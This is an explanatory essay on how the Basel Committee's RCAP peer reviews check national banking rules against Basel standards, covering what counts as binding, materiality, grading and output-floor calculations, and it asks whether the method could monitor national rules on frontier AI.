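# Basel Committee peer reviews as a model for monitoring national rules on frontier AI

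## Why banking regulators agree common standards and check one another's rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum rules for banks operating across borders. Since 2012 it has run the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), under which regulators from several member countries compare another member's banking rules with the agreed text and publish a grade. The Committee cannot fine a government, overrule a parliament or close a bank, so any effect the programme has comes from publicity and the opinion of other regulators.

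### The Committee and its standards

The Committee dates from 1974. *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024) describes its growth from a small forum for supervisors from the G7 countries into a body whose members oversee more than 90% of the world's banking assets. Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee, so this is an insider's account. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is usually a country, but the European Union has its own seat alongside eight of its member states, and the Committee's peer review programme, the RCAP, assesses the EU as a single unit. Russia's central bank is still listed, although the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee in Basel, Switzerland, has suspended the Russian bank's access to meetings.

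Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and takes decisions by consensus, and those decisions have no legal force. The charter is not a treaty, and the Committee is not an international organisation in the legal sense. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* discusses this status. Lawyers call such rules soft law, meaning that public authorities promise one another to follow them but no court can enforce the promise.

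A Basel standard reaches a bank in stages. The Committee puts a draft out for public comment, normally for 90 days, then settles the text. For major decisions it also seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, which is made up of the member countries' central bank governors and heads of supervision. Each member then has to turn the text into binding domestic rules, a step called transposition, by a deadline the Committee sets. In the EU, the Commission proposes legislation, the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament adopt it, and most of the resulting capital rules bind banks in every member state directly. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issue the rules. A bank has a legal duty only once the domestic rules are in place, and it owes that duty to its own supervisor.

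The standards are minimums, so members can adopt stricter rules. If a member cannot adopt the text literally, the charter calls for the closest possible equivalent. RCAP assessors look for deviations, which are points where domestic rules are weaker than the standard.

### The capital ratio and Basel III

Much of the dispute over transposition concerns the capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and that it never has to repay. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Implementation of Basel II.5, Basel III, and Harmonization* likens it to a cushion against sudden shocks, such as a wave of loan defaults, that could otherwise make the bank insolvent. Risk-weighted assets are the total of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a factor for its riskiness. A bank with capital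 of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 has a capital ratio of 10%.

A regulator can loosen capital requirements without changing the required percentage by letting banks report lower risk-weighted assets. Suppose the 1,000 of risk-weighted assets in that calculation came from 2,000 of loans with a risk weight of 50%. If a national rule lets the bank use 40% instead, its risk-weighted assets fall to 800 and its ratio rises to 12.5%, even though its loans and capital haven't changed. Someone comparing it with a foreign bank at 10% would wrongly conclude that it was safer, unless they had read both countries' rules.

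The Committee wrote the Basel III standards after the 2008 financial crisis. They raised the amount of capital banks must hold and tightened the definition of capital. According to a 2013 VoxEU column, the key requirement, for common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), rose from 2% to 7% of risk-weighted assets. Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. (The ratio for the bank in the example is 100 / 2,000, or 5%, whichever risk weight its regulator allows.) Two liquidity standards require banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a short, severe loss of funding and to have stable funding over a longer period. Another standard limits how much a bank can have at stake with any one borrower or connected group.

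Those parts came first, between 2010 and 2014. *Just get it done* (Esho 2025), a speech by the Committee's secretary general at the time, reports that every member has since adopted them. They left the calculation of risk-weighted assets largely unchanged. The Committee revised that calculation in a second set of reforms, finished between 2017 and 2019, which members were to apply from January 2023. According to the Committee, 47% of member jurisdictions had the whole second set in force at the end of September 2026. The market risk standards were furthest behind, while the revised standards for credit risk and operational risk were in force in about 85% of member jurisdictions.

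### Why agreement was not enough

Countries had missed Basel deadlines well before 2026. Most provisions of Basel II, the package before Basel III, were due by the end of 2006. The Basel Committee's *Report to G20 Leaders on Basel III implementation* (2012) shows that 21 of 27 member countries had Basel II fully in place in May 2012, more than five years after that deadline. The United States was among the other six. Its largest banks were calculating their ratios under both Basel I and Basel II, but Basel I remained the legal minimum.

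This led to a public quarrel in June 2011. Michel Barnier, the European commissioner for financial regulation, had written to Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, pointing out that Washington had still not implemented Basel II. "The level playing field must be a reality, not an empty slogan," Barnier wrote, according to Banking Day's *US, EU wrangle over Basel III*. Geithner's published schedule for their meeting affirmed the US commitment to the Basel agreements and its "firm expectation that others do the same". Barnier then promised at the Brookings Institution in Washington that the EU would apply Basel III to 8,232 banks, compared with 20 in the United States, according to the transcript, *The Shape of E.U. Financial Regulation* (2011).

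That comparison is a poor measure of compliance because Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks. A country could meet its commitment by applying them to 20 banks, while another could fall short by applying a weaker version to thousands. The VoxEU column disagreed with Barnier and concluded that the United States was more likely than the EU to follow the accord's terms. In 2011 nobody had published a line-by-line comparison that could settle the matter.

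Some of the American delay had a legitimate legal cause, which Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, explained in *The International Agenda for Financial Regulation* (Tarullo, 2011). The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis, ordered agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, but parts of Basel 2.5, a 2009 tightening of the rules on banks' trading, relied on those ratings. The US agencies left these parts out of their first proposal while they worked on a substitute. Foreign supervisors would have found it hard to distinguish this kind of legal obstacle from deliberate delay.

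Supervisors cared about weak rules in other countries for two reasons, competition and contagion. Weak rules let a country's banks lend more on the same capital, at least for a while, which puts pressure on regulators elsewhere to match them. Esho calls the result a "race to the bottom". A bank that fails under lax rules can also damage its creditors in countries with strict ones. Stefan Ingves, governor of Sweden's central bank and chair of the Basel Committee when the RCAP began, warned in *Regulatory reform* (2012) that risk "will flow to wherever it is underpriced".

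Tarullo recalled that at the height of the crisis, investors looked at common equity and virtually ignored the official Basel I and Basel II ratio. Regulators could no longer assume that anyone believed a bank's reported figure, even where the rules behind it were sound.

### The start of the RCAP

Until then the Committee had never put its members through peer review. According to Das and Byres, it had left implementation to each jurisdiction's discretion and assessment to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose reviews covered banking and financial supervision more broadly.

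In a 2011 speech, Tarullo argued that international rules bring their benefits only if every jurisdiction implements them rigorously, so somebody has to monitor them. Tarullo wanted supervisors to do this themselves and report the results to the public. A formal dispute procedure like that of the World Trade Organization, Tarullo warned, could undermine cooperation among supervisors, who need one another's help when a cross-border bank gets into trouble.

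The Basel Committee's oversight body endorsed the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in January 2012, and reviews of the European Union, Japan and the United States began in February. The Basel Committee (2012) announced the programme in April, when Ingves said that consistent implementation would help restore confidence in capital ratios. According to the summary of the Committee's founding document, *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment programme*, the RCAP works through dialogue among members and "peer pressure if needed".

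The programme had three levels. At Level 1, the Committee tracked timeliness by scoring each jurisdiction from 1 (no published draft) to 4 (final rule in force), without assessing the rule's content. At Level 2, teams of supervisors from other members assessed consistency by comparing domestic regulations with the Basel text line by line and grading them on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant.

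At Level 3, the Committee went beyond the rules and checked outcomes at individual banks, particularly whether banks holding the same assets calculated similar risk-weighted totals. It tested this by giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios. *Global Consistency in Financial Regulation* (Byres, 2013) reports that when banks assigned risk weights to four of the world's largest banks, the highest answer was about twice the lowest, even after the top and bottom quarters of the answers were excluded.

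The levels need separate checks because a jurisdiction can do well on one and badly on the next. A government can enact a weakened rule on time, or copy the Basel text faithfully while its banks' internal models understate risk. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) records that the Committee dropped the numbering in October 2013. The work continued along the same lines, but Level 1 became "monitoring" and the other two became branches of "consistency assessments", one for jurisdictions' rules and one for outcomes at banks.

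Byres, who was secretary general at the time, hesitated to call any of this policing, because the Committee had "no enforcement power beyond the power of peer pressure and public disclosure". He compared it to truth in advertising. If a bank reports a "Basel ratio" under rules that fall short of Basel, investors should be able to see the gap and discount the number. Disclosure can work this way, but only if someone with money at stake reads the reports. Taking part also depends on goodwill. Esho says that members volunteer for review, while the charter lists undergoing reviews among members' commitments. These descriptions are compatible because the commitment is not legally binding.

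### The Financial Stability Board

The Basel Committee deals only with banks, while the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates work across the whole financial system, including securities markets, insurance and the winding up of large firms that fail. The FSB took its present form in 2009 at the request of the G20, the group of large economies whose leaders directed much of the response to the crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and territories, as well as EU institutions, the IMF, the World Bank and standard-setting bodies. One of these bodies is the Basel Committee, which sends its RCAP reports to the FSB.

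Under the Financial Stability Board's charter (2012), member jurisdictions commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, among other things. Under a later article, the charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so these commitments are also soft law, though the Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* calls peer review "an obligation of membership". The Board reviews individual countries and also conducts thematic reviews, which compare many members on one subject.

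The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is accountable to the G20 and reports to it. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, addressed the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) to ministers before their October meeting in Bangkok. In 2025, the FSB began a review of its own monitoring at the request of South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency. The *FSB Chair's foreword to the FSB Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that full, timely and consistent implementation across the reforms is still some way off, and says the FSB will look for the root causes of the slowdown. That is sobering after more than a decade of peer review, but it does not show that the reviews failed, since implementation might have been worse without them.

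### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models count therefore changes as newer ones overtake them.

If governments agreed standards for frontier AI models, they would be in roughly the same position as bank supervisors in 2011. Each would have to write the standards into its own law and might be tempted to go easier on its own companies, and none could be sure what the others had done without reading their rules. Under the Basel method, peers compare national rules with an agreed text and publish a grade. Whether this method could track how faithfully governments put agreed frontier AI standards into law depends partly on how well it has worked for banks, and partly on whether frontier AI has an agreed text to compare national rules with.

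## What the assessors compare, and who they are

RCAP assessors follow the Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments*, published on 3 December 2025 to replace a 2022 edition. The handbook governs the two rounds now under way, one on the leverage ratio and one on the revised calculation of risk-weighted assets.

### Completeness and consistency

Assessors go through the standard line by line and check whether the domestic rules contain each provision, which the Committee calls completeness, and whether the domestic version matches it in substance, which it calls consistency. For example, a standard might set a risk weight of 50% for a class of loans and require banks to publish the total every quarter. A national rulebook that omits the publication requirement would be incomplete, while one that includes it but sets the weight at 40% would be complete but inconsistent.

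Assessors start by comparing the national rules with the Basel text word for word, but they then apply a principle that the Committee calls "substance over form". A country meets a Basel provision if the substance of that provision appears anywhere in its domestic rules. For example, if the Basel text asks for a calculation every quarter and the national rule asks for one at the end of March, June, September and December, the duty is the same, so there is no deviation. The principle can also count against a country that copies a Basel sentence exactly, if a definition elsewhere in national law narrows one of its terms and so weakens the rule.

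Two assessors cover each area. The primary assessor reads the domestic rules and flags everything that is not clearly compliant. The secondary assessor reviews the flagged items and strikes out those that make no practical difference. The remaining items go to the assessed authority with requests for explanations or data. This arrangement is better at removing false alarms than at catching oversights, because the secondary assessor doesn't normally have to read the whole regulation and may well not see a weakness that the primary assessor missed. The Basel Committee partly allows for this by telling assessors to flag anything they are unsure about at this stage.

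The report also gives the country's reasons for departing from the standard, but these don't excuse the departure. Under the current handbook, a team would describe a legal obstacle like the one the Dodd-Frank Act created for the American agencies, but would still count any resulting weakness as a deviation unless the Basel text itself offered an alternative. A national rule that gives banks a longer transition than the standard allows is also a deviation.

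A report can list the same weak definition several times. If a country defines exposures too narrowly in its standard method for credit risk, and its rules for banks' own models use the same definition, the team normally lists the deviation under both headings. A deviation that an earlier team found in one standard also carries over to any other standard that relies on the first.

When a passage in a standard is unclear, assessors may consult the Committee's published answers to frequently asked questions, but they cannot find a deviation on the basis of an answer alone. If they still can't settle what the passage requires, they may leave the point out and refer it to the Committee. A later clarification does not change a grade that the Committee has already published.

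### Which documents count as rules

One country may put in a statute what another puts in a regulator's circular, so assessors need a way to decide which documents count. The general expectation is that members implement Basel standards through laws and regulations that bind banks and that the authorities can enforce. But the Basel Committee also accepts guidelines and other documents if they are binding by law or in practice. It gives seven criteria:

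1. The document has a place in a clear and transparent legal hierarchy.
2. It is public and easy to find.
3. The authorities have communicated it properly, and banks and supervisors regard it as binding.
4. A court would generally uphold it, and precedent supports that expectation.
5. Banks understand the consequences of a breach, which have the same practical effect as those of breaking a law or regulation.
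6. Its language is clear and agrees with the Basel provision in substance and spirit.
7. Its substance is likely to stay in force for the foreseeable future.

There is no explicit rule for a document that meets some of these criteria and fails others, which leaves the team to weigh them.

A guideline that a central bank has published and that every bank obeys could qualify. The third criterion is easy to meet, because assessors ask only whether banks think that ignoring the document would bring a specific sanction or at least risk "the regulator's general displeasure". The fourth and fifth are harder, because obedience alone doesn't show that a court would uphold the guideline or that a breach would have the same effect as breaking a law. In some countries the court's ruling would depend on whether the regulator used its powers properly when it issued the document. Assessors can ask third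 parties about a guideline's status. They can also rely on an earlier team's finding if the country still has the same legal framework and uses the same instruments.

Even a guideline that qualifies can implement only part of a standard, because the Committee wants the "key elements" in laws and regulations and reserves guidance for interpretation and clarification. It doesn't define a key element. A minimum capital ratio is surely one, and a note on how to classify a rare type of loan probably isn't, but many requirements between these two are hard to classify.

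A draft rule does not count, because it does not bind banks and the authority can still amend or abandon it. Assessors may read the draft, which saves time if the authority later adopts it, but the rule counts only if the authority finalises it by the cut-off date. If the authority misses that date, the team may list the draft for a later team to examine.

The handbook does not cover voluntary codes, so their treatment has to be inferred from the seven criteria. A code that companies may sign or ignore, and may leave when they like, can still be public and clearly written. If the regulator presses companies to sign, the code might even pass the displeasure test. But there would be no legal duty for a court to enforce against a company that never signed, and a breach would not have the same effect as breaking a law. Since signatories can leave, assessors would also have little reason to expect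 the commitments to last. They would probably treat the code's provisions as missing from the country's rules, even if every company followed them. By the same criteria, a government that relied on voluntary promises from frontier AI companies would get no credit for them.

The answer would be different if a statute imposed the duty and accepted adherence to the code as one way of meeting it. The statute would then be the binding document, and assessors could read the code as an explanation of what the statute requires.

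### What the assessors leave out

Some Basel provisions let national authorities choose between options. Assessors don't judge how a country uses this national discretion, although the report lists the country's choices. Two countries can therefore comply in full and still have different rules.

Assessors also examine only the text of the rules. If a regulation matches the standard, they do not have to verify that banks obey it. They do not assess the quality of supervision, which the IMF and the World Bank review against a separate set of Basel principles, or give opinions on the soundness of a country's legal system.

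The two current rounds also omit the definition of capital, the numerator of both ratios, because teams assessed it between 2012 and 2016. The new reports refer back to deviations found in those years where they could affect a bank's reported risk-based ratio. To see the whole ratio, a reader has to combine an old report with a new one.

### Why stricter rules cannot make up for weaker ones

Basel standards are minimums, so assessors treat stricter domestic rules as compliant and list them in an annex. But under the Basel Committee's method, a stricter rule in one area cannot offset a deviation in another.

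Suppose a bank has 2,000 in loans, and the standard sets a risk weight of 50% and a minimum capital ratio of 7%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are 1,000, so it needs 70 in capital. Its home country applies a risk weight of 40% but requires a ratio of 9%, so the bank needs 9% of 800, which is 72. The country requires slightly more capital than the standard does, but assessors would still record the 40% risk weight as a deviation.

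This can look harsh, and the handbook doesn't argue for it, but there are reasons for it. With capital of 72, the bank in the example would report a ratio of 9%, while the Basel calculation would give 7.2%, so the published figure would still mislead investors. Offsetting would also require assessors to weigh unlike things against each other, such as a higher capital minimum and a missing disclosure rule, and every government would have its own idea of the right weights.

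Because of the no-offset rule, the result shows how closely a country followed the text but gives little indication of how strict its rules are overall. A country with tougher rules on the whole could be rated below one that copied the minimums.

### From self-assessment to publication

An assessment generally takes about twelve months, or up to fourteen with the preparation of the first questionnaire. The Basel Committee gives this illustrative timetable, in which the secretariat is the Committee's permanent staff:

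| Months before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 14–12 | The secretariat prepares a self-assessment form and sends it to the authority |
| 12–9 | The secretariat finds a team leader, whom the Committee's secretary general approves |
| 9 | The team leader and the secretariat set up an Assessment Team and a separate Review Team |
| 9–6 | The team leader and the authority agree a scoping note |
| 8–6 | The authority returns its self-assessment |
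| 6–4 | Assessors compare the rules, question the authority and share their first findings |
| 3.5–3 | The authority receives a draft report with preliminary grades |
| 3–2.5 | The authority comments on the draft, and the cut-off date falls |
| 2.5–1.5 | The Review Team receives the revised draft and comments on it |
| 1–0.5 | The team leader finalises the report and the secretariat sends it to the Committee |
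| 0 | The Committee publishes the report |

The assessed authority makes the first comparison itself, in a self-assessment. Along with this, it explains which kinds of legal instrument it uses and how they rank. If its rules are not in English, it must also allow time for translation, and the secretariat tries to include assessors who can check the translations.

The scoping note sets the standards under review, the timetable and a sample of banks. Assessors use the sample to estimate how much each deviation matters, and this estimate affects the grade. The sample must normally cover at least 60% of the banking assets held by banks subject to the standard, and it should include the internationally active banks and represent the different types of bank in the country. The authority has to agree to the note, so it has some say over which banks supply the evidence. The secretariat can recommend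 changes to guard against a biased sample.

After the first comparison, the team discusses its findings with the authority, in person if the team leader thinks a visit is worthwhile. The team may also talk to the finance ministry, rating agencies or banks. It can meet the banking industry without the domestic authorities present, which gives assessors a chance to hear a different account of how the rules work.

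The authority then sees the draft and can reply, and the published report includes its views in a separate section. Assessors must consider the authority's comments and be ready to explain how they handled the major ones. The Committee warns that the report should not become "a matter of negotiation" between the two sides.

### The cut-off date

The authority can also respond by changing its rules. A change that removes a deviation during the assessment is called a rectification, and it counts if the authority finalises it by the cut-off date. The new rule should generally also apply to banks by then, although the Basel Committee allows a short transition, in principle no longer than six months. An annex lists the rectifications.

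On the illustrative timetable, an authority has one to three and a half months between the first findings and the cut-off date. A regulator that can issue its own rules may be able to correct them in that time. A government that needs a vote in parliament usually can't, unless it has spotted the problem earlier. The self-assessment form helps authorities spot problems earlier because it arrives at least nine months before the cut-off date.

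A country that needs more time to amend its rules can formally request a delay. The team leader considers whether the planned change would be legally binding and materially improve the rules, and whether something specific to the country, such as its rule-making process, justifies the wait. The team leader then makes a recommendation to the Committee. The delay should ordinarily last no more than one quarter, and it should not widen the assessment much or break a public commitment made by the Committee. Without a delay, later amendments go into the follow-up process and do not change the published findings.

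When assessors estimate how much a deviation could matter in future, the cut-off date also requires them to ignore rule changes that the government only plans to make. They may take account of a law that has been enacted but is not yet in force.

### Review and approval

The Review Team usually has three or four members, including a senior member of the secretariat. They must be independent of both the assessed jurisdiction and the Assessment Team. Their main job is to check whether the draft focuses on substance, whether its grades are proportionate to the deviations it reports, and whether it is consistent with earlier assessments. They can ask to see the underlying information.

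The Policy and Standards Group, a body within the Committee that maintains the assessment method, receives the draft without the grades. It deals with questions about the method or the meaning of a standard, so withholding the grades should make it harder for members to argue for a definition based on how it would affect the result. A Peer Review Board handles disputes that the assessed jurisdiction or either team wants to take further. It consists of the Committee's chair and secretary general and the co-chairs of the Policy and Standards Group.

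The Basel Committee approves the final report by consensus. The assessed member may comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision. If the other members cannot fully agree at that meeting, the minority's views go into footnotes. Without this rule, a single government friendly to the assessed member could hold up an unwelcome report.

### Peers as judges

Assessors come from the Committee's member organisations or its observers. A typical team for the leverage ratio has a leader and four assessors and covers several jurisdictions at once, while a typical team for risk-weighted assets has a leader and six assessors and covers one. The secretariat picks the assessors in consultation with the team leader, looking for expertise and a geographical mix. No team should have ties to the jurisdiction it assesses.

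That rule stops assessors from judging their own jurisdiction's rules, but they may still expect officials from the jurisdiction they assess to judge theirs later. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists 19 jurisdictions, each due for one assessment on the leverage ratio and one on risk-weighted assets by the middle of 2030. The Committee dates its first leverage ratio reports to October 2026. Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were in the first group, while China, the European Union, Indonesia and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027. An American official who assessed Japan in 2026 could have expected a Japanese official to assess the American rules a few months later.

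These encounters also recur over many years. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists reports on Japan's rules from 2012, 2016 and 2022, before the latest round. Supervisors who meet this often have an obvious reason to go easy on one another, even without an explicit agreement. Each assessor could give a colleague the benefit of the doubt and hope for the same in return. Judging substance over form leaves room for this, since a lenient assessor can always say that a difference in the rules has no practical effect.

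Assessors also have some reason to be strict. If Japan's rules are weaker than the standard, Japanese banks may gain an advantage over the American assessor's own banks. It is hard to know in advance how far this offsets the temptation to be lenient. The incentive to be strict is probably weakest where the assessor's own country deviates from the standard in the same way and would like the deviation to be judged harmless.

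The safeguards mostly make leniency harder to hide. Two people work on each area, assessors have to explain their assumptions, and the Review Team compares the draft with earlier reports. A team that covers several jurisdictions at once would also find it awkward to excuse in one country what it criticised in another. But preliminary findings and grades stay confidential until the Committee approves the report, so an outsider may not learn that a grade improved during the review.

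The Review Team and the Peer Review Board consist of people from member authorities and the secretariat, so no outsider has a formal part in the review. The Basel Committee requires a new board only if more than one board member has a conflict of interest.

The Basel standards and the domestic rules are both public, so a bank, a journalist or a rival government can repeat the comparison and point to a deviation that the assessors missed or excused. This is the best outside check on the assessment. Outsiders have a much harder time checking how much a deviation matters, because that often depends on data that banks supply for the assessment, and the annex on the subject contains only a summary.

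## How a difference from the standard becomes a grade

Assessors end their comparison with a list of deviations. The grade depends on how much these deviations matter, which the Basel Committee calls their materiality. A country with twenty trivial deviations can therefore get a better grade than one with a single serious deviation.

### Financial stability and fair competition

Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), assessors consider how deviations affect financial stability and fair competition between banks from different countries.

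A deviation can matter for bank safety or for international competition without mattering for both. Suppose a country sets too low a risk weight for mortgages, and only domestic lenders offer them. If house prices fall, those lenders may run short of capital, but no foreign bank has lost business to them. A weak rule on lending to multinational companies could instead help a strong bank undercut foreign rivals without putting that bank in real danger.

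Assessors judge harm to both stability and competition from the same measure, which is a deviation's effect on the ratios that the sample banks report. The Committee doesn't tell them whether to average this effect across the sample or look at the most affected bank. If a deviation raises one bank's capital ratio by two percentage points and leaves three similar banks unchanged, the average effect is half a point. An assessor worried about competition would give more weight to the two-point increase at the one bank.

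A deviation sometimes causes harm outside the country under review. The Committee scores the world's most systemically important banks, and those with higher scores must hold more capital. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments* (2018) pointed out that a deviation that affects these scores could change the ranking, and so the capital requirements for banks in other countries.

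### Deviations with and without a number

To measure a deviation, the team asks for data from the sample banks and estimates what their ratios would be if the national rule matched the Basel text. If the banks can't supply the data, the team uses rougher evidence, such as the size of the affected loan portfolio, the number of banks in that line of business or an earlier impact study.

The estimated effect of a difference can also depend on the date of the data. A bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares its easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a month of stress, can change from month to month. For that standard, the 2018 and 2022 editions of the Basel Committee's handbook told teams to collect data for three dates and use the highest estimate.

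Other deviations are non-quantifiable, either because data are missing or because the provision does not directly affect a ratio. Rules on disclosure and on the governance of internal models are non-quantifiable for the second reason. If a country omits a disclosure rule, its banks' capital ratios do not change, but investors know less about how the banks calculated them.

Assessors judge these deviations by how much doubt they create about the accuracy of a bank's capital figure or the quality of its risk management. They consider which banks a deviation affects and how much of those banks' business it covers. A provision that is missing entirely normally counts for more than one that is only partly missing. The Committee called this approach "subjective judgment" until 2025 and now calls it "expert judgment", but the considerations it lists have hardly changed.

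A review of frontier AI rules would probably rely mostly on this kind of judgement. A duty to report serious incidents, or to test a model before release, doesn't affect anything like a capital ratio, so assessors would have no figure to recalculate.

### Effects within three years

A weak rule can be harmless today because no bank does the business it covers. Assessors therefore also estimate potential materiality, meaning whether the deviation has a reasonable chance of becoming significant within the next three years.

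Suppose a country has weak rules on banks' internal models, but all its banks use risk weights fixed by the regulator. The deviation has no current effect. But if two large banks are preparing to switch to internal models, assessors would have good reason to call the deviation potentially material.

The team has to describe realistic scenarios in which the deviation would matter, estimate how likely they are and work out which banks they would affect. It can draw on outside evidence, such as IMF forecasts or rating agencies' records of how often borrowers move from one rating to another. The Basel Committee wants a conservative view in doubtful cases. The team keeps deviations that are not even potentially material in the report and explains why they don't matter.

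A lending boom can outlast the three-year horizon before losses appear, so a rule that is dangerous only in a severe downturn could be judged immaterial if the assessors saw no downturn coming. Assessors would catch more of these cases with a longer horizon, but their estimates would involve much more guesswork.

### Four grades separated by words

The team grades each component of a standard and then the standard as a whole. In both cases it uses the same four grades, which the Basel Committee defines by the combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or the level playing field:

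| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | No impact, or the team found no deviations |
| Largely compliant | A "limited" impact |
| Partially non-compliant | A "significant" impact |
| Non-compliant | A "severe" impact, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standards |

"No impact" can include cases where the probability of an impact is very low. The definitions refer to financial stability *or* the level playing field, so serious damage to competition is enough for a poor grade even if no bank is in danger. A component that is irrelevant to a country, such as rules for a type of model that its banks are not allowed to use, can receive "non-applicable" instead of a grade.

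The Committee defines the boundaries between grades in words, without numerical thresholds. The 2018 and 2022 handbooks contain no numerical benchmarks in their sections on materiality and grading. The 2025 handbook describes its guidance as focusing on "benchmarks", but it contains no numerical ones either.

Assessors have no threshold for grading, so they compare the size of an effect with the findings of earlier assessments. This should help keep grades comparable, but a lenient early grade could also make later grades lenient.

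Leaving out numerical thresholds has some advantages. If the Committee announced that an effect of half a percentage point counted as limited, a government would know exactly how far it could weaken its rules without getting a lower grade. A numerical threshold also wouldn't help in grading a missing disclosure rule. The Committee says it does not want the assessments to become "mechanical exercises". The drawback is that an outsider with all the figures still can't derive the grade, and two competent teams could reach different grades from the same evidence.

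The definitions of the grades changed in 2025. Under the Basel Committee's 2018 and 2022 versions, a country could get the third grade because its rules failed to satisfy "key provisions", even without a finding about the effect of that failure. To be compliant, it had to satisfy all the minimum provisions. The current definitions drop the distinction between minor and key provisions and base the grade only on the combined effect of any gaps. On a literal reading, a country can now miss a provision and still be compliant, provided the omission has no impact. A better grade under the new definitions would therefore not by itself prove that a country's rules had improved.

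### From single deviations to an overall grade

Current assessments of the leverage ratio have four graded components, and those of risk-weighted assets have eight. Of those eight, credit risk and market risk have two each, one for the regulator's standardised method and one for banks' internal models. The other four are operational risk, disclosure, a limit called the output floor, and the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party's credit has weakened.

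For each component, the team goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the combined effect of the quantifiable deviations and chooses a preliminary grade.
2. It considers the non-quantifiable deviations, and either keeps that grade or lowers it.
3. It checks that the result fits the definition of the grade.

To see how this works, take an invented country whose only bank has capital of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000. The country's rules set too low a risk weight for mortgages. They also leave some fee income out of the calculation for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from fraud, system failures and the like. The team recalculates the bank's ratio with these deviations removed:

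| Rules applied | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| National rules as enacted | 1,000 | 10.00% |
| Basel risk weight for mortgages | 1,060 | 9.43% |
| Basel rules for mortgages and fee income | 1,100 | 9.09% |

The bank's published ratio is 0.91 percentage points higher than it would be under the standard. In this simple case, the effects on risk-weighted assets add up exactly (60 + 40 = 100), but the effects on the ratio, with each rule corrected separately, total about 0.95 points. Correcting only the fee income rule, for example, would lower the ratio to 9.62%.

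The team starts with the standardised method for credit risk. Suppose it considers the extra 60 from mortgages a limited effect and gives a preliminary grade of largely compliant. It then finds that the national rules omit a requirement for banks to check borrowers themselves instead of relying only on credit ratings. Nobody can quantify the effect of this omission, but the team thinks it makes the capital figure less reliable. The team can either keep or lower the preliminary grade, and here lowers it to partially non-compliant. It grades operational risk largely compliant because of the missing fee income, and the other six components compliant.

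The team sets the overall grade by considering the combined effect of the deviations, here the extra 100 in risk-weighted assets, rather than by averaging these eight grades. It then takes account of the missing borrower checks, and again it can only keep the grade or lower it.

The team then applies a further limit: the overall grade should be no more than one notch above that of the worst component. Since credit risk is partially non-compliant, the country should get no better than largely compliant overall, even though six of its eight components are fully compliant.

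It could still be graded partially non-compliant. One team might call the effect limited because the bank, at 9.09%, remains comfortably above a 7% requirement, while another might call it significant because the bank's risk-weighted assets should be 10% higher. Both would have their facts right, and the definitions don't settle which judgment is correct.

The 2018 handbook called the one-notch limit a "constraint", but in 2022 the Basel Committee made it a "soft expectation" to leave more room for judgement. This is reasonable up to a point, because the limit treats a failure in disclosure like a failure in credit risk, even though the credit risk failure will often affect far more of a bank's business. But a team can now give a good overall grade to a country with a very weak component, as long as it explains why.

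The Basel Committee bars teams from raising a grade when they consider the non-quantifiable deviations. It doesn't repeat the ban for the last check, when the team compares the result with the definition of the grade, and it lets teams adapt the guidance if they explain their adjustments. A team that wanted to raise a grade could therefore probably do so, though it would have to put its reasons in the report.

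### Why the effects cannot always be added together

Adding up the deviations works in the example because each one directly changes the bank's risk-weighted assets. The output floor complicates this.

With their supervisor's approval, large banks may use internal models to calculate risk-weighted assets. These models often produce lower totals than the standardised method, in which the regulator fixes the risk weights. The output floor limits the benefit. Once fully phased in, it stops a bank from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standardised total:

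reported risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled total) and (72.5% × standardised total)

The floor has an effect, or "binds", only when it is higher than the modelled total. Suppose a bank's models give 720, and its standardised total under national rules is 960. The floor is 72.5% of 960, or 696, so the bank reports 720.

Now suppose the national rules set the standardised risk weights too low for loans to small firms and for loans to property developers. Correcting either weight would add 20 to the standardised total but wouldn't change the modelled total.

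| Risk weights corrected | Standardised total | Output floor | Reported risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 960 | 696 | 720 |
| Small firms only | 980 | 710.5 | 720 |
| Property developers only | 980 | 710.5 | 720 |
| Both | 1,000 | 725 | 725 |

Correcting both deviations makes the floor bind and raises the reported total from 720 to 725. A team that tested each deviation separately would find no effect and might conclude that neither mattered. A government that fixed only one of the weights would get no credit in this calculation, because the bank would still report 720.

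Adding the separate effects can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose a bank's modelled total and its output floor are both 700, and the bank reports whichever is larger. Correcting a weak rule on models would raise the modelled total to 720, and correcting a weak standardised risk weight would raise the floor to 720. Either correction alone would add 20 to the reported figure, but both together would still add only 20, rather than 40.

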